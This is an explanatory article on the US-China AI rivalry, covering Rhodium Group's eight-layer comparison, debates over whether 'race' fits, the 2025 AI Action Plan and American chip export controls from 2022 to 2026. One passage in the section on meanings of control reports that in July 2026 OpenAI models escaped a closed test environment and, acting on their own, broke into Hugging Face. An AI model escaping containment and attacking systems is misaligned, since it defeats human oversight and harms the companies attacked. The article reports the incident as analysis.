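# Whether any one country can control AI: the AI race as a national-security competition

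## The claim that no country can control AI, and what control means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that people use intelligence to do, such as writing, programming, planning or recognising what is in a photograph. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. Since 2025 the American government has described the rivalry between the two countries as a race that one of them will win. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made "dominance" the goal. In September 2026 President Donald Trump argued against slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

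A number of scholars and former officials argue that no country can win control of AI. AI depends on minerals, machines, chips, electricity, models, customers and skilled people in many countries, and in their view no government can hold enough of these to dictate to all the others. As of 4 December 2026, no government does. It is harder to say whether one could, partly because "control" means several different things in this debate, and partly because AI has more parts than the word suggests.

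### The layers of AI

A chatbot is the end product of a long supply chain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, divides that chain into eight layers and compares China with its rivals in each. The study covers events up to July 2026.

At the most basic level, AI depends on minerals and energy. Makers of chips, cables and motors need materials such as germanium and rare earths, and China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 materials that Rhodium Group counts as critical. Data centres also need a lot of electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. But Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, so 280 gigawatts of data centres with Chinese hardware would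 provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts with American hardware.

A few firms, among them ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, build the most advanced chipmaking machines, and foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC's capacity for its most advanced processes is more than eleven times what the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC have for an older one. AI chips also need special fast memory, roughly 85 percent of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Analysts call stages like these chokepoints because they have so few suppliers that one can halt everyone further along the supply chain.

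Data centres use the chips' processing power, known as compute, to train AI models and then run them for customers. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. American developers mostly keep the trained parameters of their frontier models secret and sell access, while Chinese developers have mostly published theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and change. Applications and devices, from office software to factory robots, come last.

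The people who build AI are harder to tie to one country, because they move, and researchers go where they have the compute to run experiments. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all stem from its shortage of compute.

Rhodium Group compares China with a bloc rather than the United States alone. The bloc consists of the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Rhodium Group rates China dominant in raw materials and devices and ahead in energy. It rates the bloc dominant in chips and data centres, slightly ahead in telecoms networks, and level with China in models. The rating for models seems inconsistent with its own finding that Chinese models trail in performance, which may be because the index uses market shares. The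 American lead in chips is in large part shared with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Rhodium Group considers China the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all the layers, which counts against the view that interdependence binds both powers equally.

### Kahl's argument against a single winner

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that countries are competing in several AI contests at once. He rejects the premise that AI is a single race with one finish line and one winner, as the race to the moon was. Countries compete to develop the best models, to control computing infrastructure, to have the world adopt their technology and standards, and to build AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one of these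 contests does not automatically bring a lead in another.

Kahl then compares the two countries' strengths. American firms have the best models, though their lead has narrowed. Their larger advantage is in compute: they control roughly 70 percent of the world's supply, while Chinese companies control about ten percent. China is better placed to spread cheap, slightly less advanced systems around the world and to put AI into machines. Kahl concludes that the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each power leads in part of the field and neither wins. He thought Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers made this outcome more likely. The United States would then have to compete for the long term while working with China on the risks they share.

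The argument depends heavily on the claim that advantages do not carry over. Kahl offered some evidence for it two months earlier in a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). He said that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000, even though the United States had the better models. That is good evidence that leadership in models had not spread to factories by 2024, but weaker evidence that it never will. Kahl also gave a reason to expect some spreading when he said that the countries that harness AI best will also be the ones that develop new drugs, energy technologies and missiles. Liang's complaint about compute also suggests that advantages can carry over. According to the subtitle of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, neither America nor China "can" achieve true dominance, but the essay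 itself supports the weaker claim that neither probably will.

An earlier version of the argument divides the field differently. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), count five races:

1. to innovate, above all to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest people;
2. to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
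3. to bring it into the economy while coping with the disruption;
4. to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards;
5. the race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts precautions because the others may do so.

Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead in the innovation race and call its position in the others far more precarious. China's close ties between civilian industry and the military help it turn commercial technology into weapons, its factories automate faster, and it subsidises infrastructure in poorer countries that American investors pass over. Kahl and Mitre also include a race to the bottom, which nobody should want to win, because competing hard in the other four makes it more likely, through misuse, accidental military escalation or the loss of control over a very powerful system. They still want the United States to compete, and their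 remedies include strict export controls, more energy for American developers and narrow cooperation with China on safety.

### Whether "race" is the right word

Other critics would drop the word "race" altogether. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that it misdescribes what happens when one side speeds up, because the leader's progress also shows the follower which direction to take. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that the only lasting way to win a military race of this kind is to disable the rival for good, by conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and that politicians who mean this should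 say so.

The two authors also name the best counterexamples to their view, stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage rests on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Leads therefore last much longer at some layers than at others, and an American policy aimed at the machines is more likely to work than one aimed at ideas.

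Some also question how much a country would gain from having the best model. In Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI has no clear endpoint, unlike building a bomb or landing on the moon, and that countries which put AI to wide use will gain more than the country with the best model. It still recommended competing, but as if in a marathon rather than a sprint. The economist Jason Furman, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, compares frontier models to cars that go from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers need that speed, and cybersecurity and some research need the most capable models, but most users don't.

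Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, is less categorical. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen replies that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. He thinks whether "race" is the right word depends on whether AI will outclass nuclear weapons and whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

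The historian Ferguson (2026) keeps the word "race" and sees two of them, both barely controlled, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Cai, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes "symbiotic competition" instead in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, because interlocked supply chains, common dangers and ties among researchers hold back a rivalry that might otherwise turn into confrontation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the China story to win lighter regulation and military partnerships. It quotes the analyst Samm Sacks on the method: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not make those claims false.

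### The case that a lead compounds

The critics' case would fail if a small lead grew by itself into a large one. There are respectable reasons to think it might.

One is that AI can help to build better AI. Arbel and Tokson take this up and reply that returns to technical effort usually diminish, and that hardware and electricity will hold back whoever is in front. Rivals would then catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The reply needs those diminishing returns badly, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that capability lies on a scale where it doubles every *d* months and that a rival trails by *g* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*). With a lag of six months and a doubling time of six months, the factor is two. If AI research speeds up for both sides and the doubling time falls to three months, the same lag gives a factor of four. The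 calendar shows no change, yet the advantage has doubled. (Whether a factor of four buys any power over the rival is a separate matter.)

A lead in money and talent might also compound, even without self-improving AI. More compute allows more experiments, which attract better researchers, who build models that earn the money for more compute. Evidence from Rhodium Group is mixed. American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much by 2025, so their lead in inputs grew. But the gap between American and Chinese models shrank over the same period, partly through clever engineering and partly through American inputs: rented servers, smuggled chips, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Nobody can yet say how much of China's progress depends on those inputs.

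Even a short lead can be useful. In 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software on a large scale. The head of a Chinese security firm complained that until Chinese models catch up, China lives under "one-way transparency", in which Americans can see the flaws in its systems but it cannot see the flaws in theirs. Rhodium Group expects China to have a comparable model within months, but that may be long enough for a government that intends to use its lead.

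In its extreme form, the premise is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that if the leader's period of monopoly is "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser", each government has reason to launch a system it knows to be unsafe before the other can. The more valuable the lead, the more a government risks by delaying to take precautions. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States can stay militarily ahead only by moving as fast as possible while restricting its adversaries' access to the technology.

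### Four meanings of control

In much of this dispute, people use "control" to mean different things. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which AI capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, to count as leading in AI. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. His questions involve at least three different meanings of control, and American policy adds another.

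A country has a *lead* when its best AI systems are more capable than its rivals', and the gap is usually measured in months. *Denial* means keeping rivals from obtaining a capability, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods or technology go abroad. A state can lead without denying its rivals anything, and a rival that is denied some chips may still be able to rent the same chips in a data centre abroad.

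*Dominance* is a lead large and lasting enough for one state to set the terms on which others use AI. Market share is a poor measure of it. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, said that America would be winning if 80 percent of the world used its technology, but suppliers don't control customers who can easily switch, and Rhodium Group finds that switching between models is far easier than replacing hardware. Other countries are not necessarily free just because no single state is dominant. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern AI.

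*Human control* is the ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system. A state can lose human control of its own country's systems while trying to gain control over a rival's. Efforts at one kind of control can also damage another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) maintains that the American attempt at denial has blocked an international regime for AI safety, because no such regime can work without China.

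An episode from July 2026, which Rhodium Group recounts, shows that being ahead in AI does not secure the other three kinds of control. The United States had the lead, but humans lost control of OpenAI models that escaped from a closed test environment and, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face first turned to commercial closed models, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests. It then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it ran on its own machines. Denial had not kept Zhipu from building a model good enough for the job. No American authority could set the terms on which Hugging Face used it, because nobody can revoke a model that a user has already downloaded. This one incident cannot measure how much influence the United States has over the world's use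 of AI.

### Three questions for each case

The claim that no country can control AI is too broad to test as a whole. Particular attempts at control, such as a ban on chip sales, a mineral embargo or a negotiation between presidents, are easier to judge. The same three questions apply to each: what did the state try to control, how far did it measurably succeed, and what happened to precautions?

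An answer to the question about aims has to name a layer and one of the four meanings of control, because a government that tries to deny others chips has not failed merely because it does not dominate the market for models. Success has to be measured in quantities such as months of lead, shares of supply or chips delivered, not by official announcements. Even a long run of failures would not prove that control is impossible, but a single state that maintained denial or dominance for years would seriously weaken the critics' case.

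The cause is hardest to trace when a company drops a precaution, such as testing before release, safeguards against misuse or the willingness to pause when something goes wrong. Its executives may be thinking of China or of a domestic competitor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, private laboratories have the ability to develop frontier models and most of the insight into their weaknesses, which makes those companies powers in their own right. Ferguson's two races, between states and between companies, run at the same time and often involve the same firms, so a lapse in safety can be blamed on the rivalry between states only where there is evidence that this rivalry, not the commercial one, caused it.

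## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the American case for dominance

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order uses an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence but does not define dominance. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. The new order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy.

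Vice President JD Vance presented the policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, arguing that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes him as saying that the administration would keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide". The plan quotes the first remark and adopts the second as a goal.

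### The opening claim

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out in July under the heading "Winning the Race". Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, who was then acting as national security adviser. They begin by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and give a reason why the race matters: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and will also reap broad economic and military benefits. (On the government's website, the White House's *AI Action Plan* has "security" benefits instead of military ones.)

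The signatories offer no evidence that the largest ecosystem sets the standards, and no way to measure an ecosystem's size. The choice of measure matters because neither side leads at every layer Rhodium Group rates. The signatories also invoke the space race, a comparison Kahl rejects.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not appear in the plan, a break with the Biden administration. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Several of Trump's advisers reject this. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks measures victory by market share.

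The two beliefs call for different policies, and the White House adopted some of each. Denying China chips is worth almost any loss of sales if a few months' lead at the right moment could decide the race, but every blocked sale is a small setback if market share is what counts.

### What agencies are to deregulate, build and restrict

The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the deregulation comes under innovation. Agencies are to find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI. Agencies that give out AI-related funding are to consider how a state regulates AI, and to give less where its rules might make the funding less effective. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, must review investigations from the Biden years and, where appropriate, seek to undo past orders that "unduly burden" AI innovation.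 The plan also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk.

In the plan's infrastructure section, the White House wanted data centres, power stations and chip factories built faster. It proposed exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power plants running, and adding geothermal and nuclear power. It admitted that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid. The armed forces and intelligence agencies were to get data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Agencies also had to train more electricians and ventilation technicians.

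The plan's restrictions fall mostly on foreigners. Agencies were to enforce chip export controls more strictly, extend them to components of chipmaking machines, and keep adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure, while the Commerce Department was to promote exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries. The White House acknowledged that "America and its close allies" together hold near-monopolies in much of chipmaking, so denying adversaries the technology depended on allied governments adopting American controls. If they sold China what American firms could not, the United States would impose tariffs or apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to foreign goods made with American technology.

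The plan also contains more safety work than its opening page suggests. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, preparations for AI accidents, and government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the government would run those tests "in partnership with" developers, and the plan does not require companies to submit a model or to hold it back after a bad result. The biosecurity proposals are stricter, because institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The White House wants this requirement enforced because it does not think voluntary promises are enough.

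Many supporters liked the plan for its deregulation. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the plan as a departure from Biden's "fear-based" approach.

### Fear of military and intelligence surprise

American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, an advocacy paper from a consultancy that supports the plan, argues at length for an American lead on security grounds. It argues that commanders who combine data from satellites, sensors and public sources faster than the enemy will have a decisive advantage, and that intelligence agencies with poorer models than their adversaries will miss threats. The paper expects AI to make hypersonic missiles more accurate, but says cheap drones may be the greater worry, because China is learning to mass-produce them and groups much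 weaker than states can use them too. These claims are mostly forecasts, and the paper gives no example of a battle that a better general-purpose model decided.

The narrower fear of being taken by surprise has better support. Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. Governments that missed a commercial lab's progress could also miss a secret project. The White House's response is reasonable. It told the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, and the Pentagon to regularly compare how far American and rival forces have adopted AI.

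Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, is sceptical that a lead in models brings a military advantage. Soldiers can only use certified models, and certification for sensitive national security work can take the United States more than 12 months. He cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, a lead of a few months at the frontier made no difference to the planners, because they were not using the newest models. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies have far fewer certification delays. The Pentagon could certify models faster, but it would then have less time to find out whether they are reliable.

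### Cyber capability and Claude Mythos Preview

A short lead is most likely to matter in cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it. In the plan, the White House expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and proposed a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share warnings. American Global Strategies cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, as an example of what Beijing does with AI tools, but offers no evidence that the hackers used AI.

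Graylin thought that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, proved in the spring of 2026 how briefly an advantage in AI lasts, though he writes that some people took it as proof that the United States was winning and that its strategy was correct. Unauthorised people had reportedly got access to Mythos already, and new benchmarks suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general release, was just as capable in cybersecurity. He thinks hackers and terrorists are a more certain danger than a rival state, because states fear retaliation, and that they threaten China as much as the United States.

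Graylin shows that a single company's lead is brief, but the argument is weaker for a national lead, because the company that caught up with Anthropic was also American. A government can use the months of a lead to repair its own systems, which is a good reason to want one. But a lead over China gives no protection against a criminal with an ordinary account or a stolen password. A government needs tests before release and limits on who may use the most dangerous functions to guard against that, and the plan had left both to the companies.

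Washington gave mixed signals on this in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. But Transformer also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead. That suggests some willingness to reconsider, though Transformer does not attribute it to Mythos.

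### Economic weight and the power to set standards

American Global Strategies expects AI to add trillions of dollars in economic value, bring back factories that moved to lower-wage countries, and strengthen the dollar. The White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. But in its plan it also identifies "limited and slow adoption" of AI as the bottleneck in the American economy, especially in large organisations and sectors such as healthcare, which is a reason to doubt that having the best models will bring these gains.

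Adoption also depends on price, and Graylin reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year performed within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. He also cites World Bank data indicating that AI could affect more than 60 percent of American workers and about 40 percent of Chinese ones, so the United States may have more to gain and more disruption to manage. The White House says AI will complement workers rather than replace them, but it told the Labor Department to measure job losses and help pay for rapid retraining.

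Advocates of American dominance want the United States to set standards because they think early customers become dependent on their supplier. American Global Strategies warns that within a few years Beijing could sell developing countries a complete package of chips, models and applications, tying them to Chinese technical standards and ways of governing AI. The White House complains that Chinese companies have already tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American diplomats to argue for a different approach in the standard-setting bodies, many of which it accuses of promoting burdensome regulation.

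The concern is reasonable, but it does not lead to any one policy. American Global Strategies approvingly quotes the plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem and adds that whoever has that ecosystem will have "a significant presence in the Chinese market". It also suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful. The White House used the same sentence to introduce a plan that tightens those controls.

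### Distrust of Beijing's aims

Much of the case for dominance depends on what China would do with a lead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape their obligations, and that it seeks the same one-sided advantage in technology. American Global Strategies points to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens and influence campaigns abroad, and believes the Communist Party sees AI as a way to replace the United States as the leading power. Rosen's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026) describes an April 2026 congressional hearing on the theft of American AI technology, where the chairman called the smuggling of advanced chips "a pervasive threat".

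Chinese policy documents, as Transformer summarises them, set out more practical goals than winning a race to AGI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American alarm dates from that plan. The later AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, and its urgent concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are running several different AI races.

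Some Chinese executives do want AGI, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but they have much less money for it than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A state project to build AGI would probably require gathering China's scarce compute in one place, and the Chinese government has not done that.

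Published plans are weak evidence about secret intentions, but together with the spending and the scattered compute, they are strong evidence against the claim that China was racing for a decisive strategic advantage. They do little to address the other reasons for distrust. Smuggling, surveillance and broken trade promises would worry Americans even if China had no interest in AGI, and a country can become dangerously dependent on a supplier that only wants to sell it cheap, useful software.

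The American account could also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that, as of October 2026, the rivalry did not have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but warns that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. The Action Plan appeared in July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, and Samm Sacks, the analyst Transformer interviewed, heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence for the warning, but it came from the people American safety advocates most need to succeed.

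Americans also disagree about how much China regulates its companies. American Global Strategies calls Chinese industries "very lightly regulated" and concludes that American rules would give China the lead. Graylin calls Chinese AI one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, and notes that models there go through government review before public release. Both may be true, since the first claim is about industry in general and the second is about AI, but only the second bears directly on whether AI safety rules would put American developers at a disadvantage.

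### How companies used the China argument

The companies that stand to gain from the policy have promoted the idea behind it for years. Transformer's history of the idea begins in 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

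The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes two periods in the industry's use of the arms-race argument. At first, companies used it mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a proposed law on AI accountability. Later they also used it to seek subsidies and public investment.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how industry representatives first linked unrestricted development to American values and a number of senators then adopted the argument. The investor Marc Andreessen says he has seen the same effect in private meetings. In his account, reported by the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, policymakers who start out in favour of regulation decide that American companies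 must succeed once he mentions China.

By the time the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, nearly everyone was using the argument about competition with China. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cites it in support of every proposal, even looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds milder versions of the argument in the submissions of Anthropic, which referred to China's work on powerful systems with military uses, and Google, which wrote of a "global AI competition". Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts, and Sacks had invested in several AI companies. When the plan appeared, the White House collected the industry's praise in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

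Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the forthcoming paper, goes furthest. In a conclusion quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

That conclusion can be true of where the story came from without making its supporters insincere. Transformer accepts that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Biden's senior officials seem to have been among them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with those officials came back to China, whatever they said in public. Some of the people who shaped the Biden chip controls came from institutes that the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy had funded out of concern about global catastrophes.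 (The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

The companies also disagree about what competition with China requires. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agrees that the most advanced chips should stay under control but sees an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Their dispute is weak evidence of what either believes, because each takes the position that suits their business. Amodei's company buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, while Su's company sells chips. Those interests could divide them even if the race with China were only a slogan to both.

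The effect on precautions is clearest in California. In 2024 state legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill did not become law, but nobody has measured how much the warning contributed.

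Companies also relaxed limits they had set for themselves. AI Now records that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google ended its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, despite protests from its employees. The companies had both a patriotic reason for these changes, rivalry with China, and a commercial one, defence contracts, and the timing fits both.

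## American export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The most sustained American attempt to keep AI from rivals targets the chips that train and run AI models. President Biden's administration began restricting their sale to China in October 2022, and the Trump administration has since tightened the rules, relaxed them and tightened them again. As of 4 December 2026, Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, but enough to build competitive models.

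### How a chip control works

Sellers apply for export licences to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The bureau rejects nearly every application it reviews under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case review". The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of goods that need a licence.

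The Bureau decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. The multiplication keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Exporters need a licence to send China an AI chip that scores 4,800 or more.

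TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but it needs American tools to do so, so the Bureau can control their export through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists new rules of this kind among the main innovations of October 2022, along with a limit on the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers anywhere in the world, even when no controlled goods were involved.

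### From near-total denial to licensed sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking machines (see its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips without reducing their processing power. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

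The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the Bureau replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without a density test, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been using intermediaries abroad. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

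Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. It had little processing power but a lot of fast memory, which suited it to running models more than training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraging companies from buying it.

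In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. The H200 has the processing power of an H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the seller must check its customers.

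| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free to sell until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free to sell until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell series) | 36,000 | Not for sale to China |

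The H20 reversal is hard to explain as an effort to deny China advanced chips, because the chip did not change between April and August 2025. The administration was also pursuing revenue and the market share by which some officials define victory. The H200 decision departs further from denial because it allowed sales of a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power.

### Renting what China could not buy

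Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could still rent computing power from chips they could not import. In October 2023 the Bureau banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, with imports well above what would be expected for their economies, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

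In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed a licence since November 2023, wherever it is located. The guidance dealt with who receives the chips, so it was harder to apply to a Malaysian company that owned the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer.

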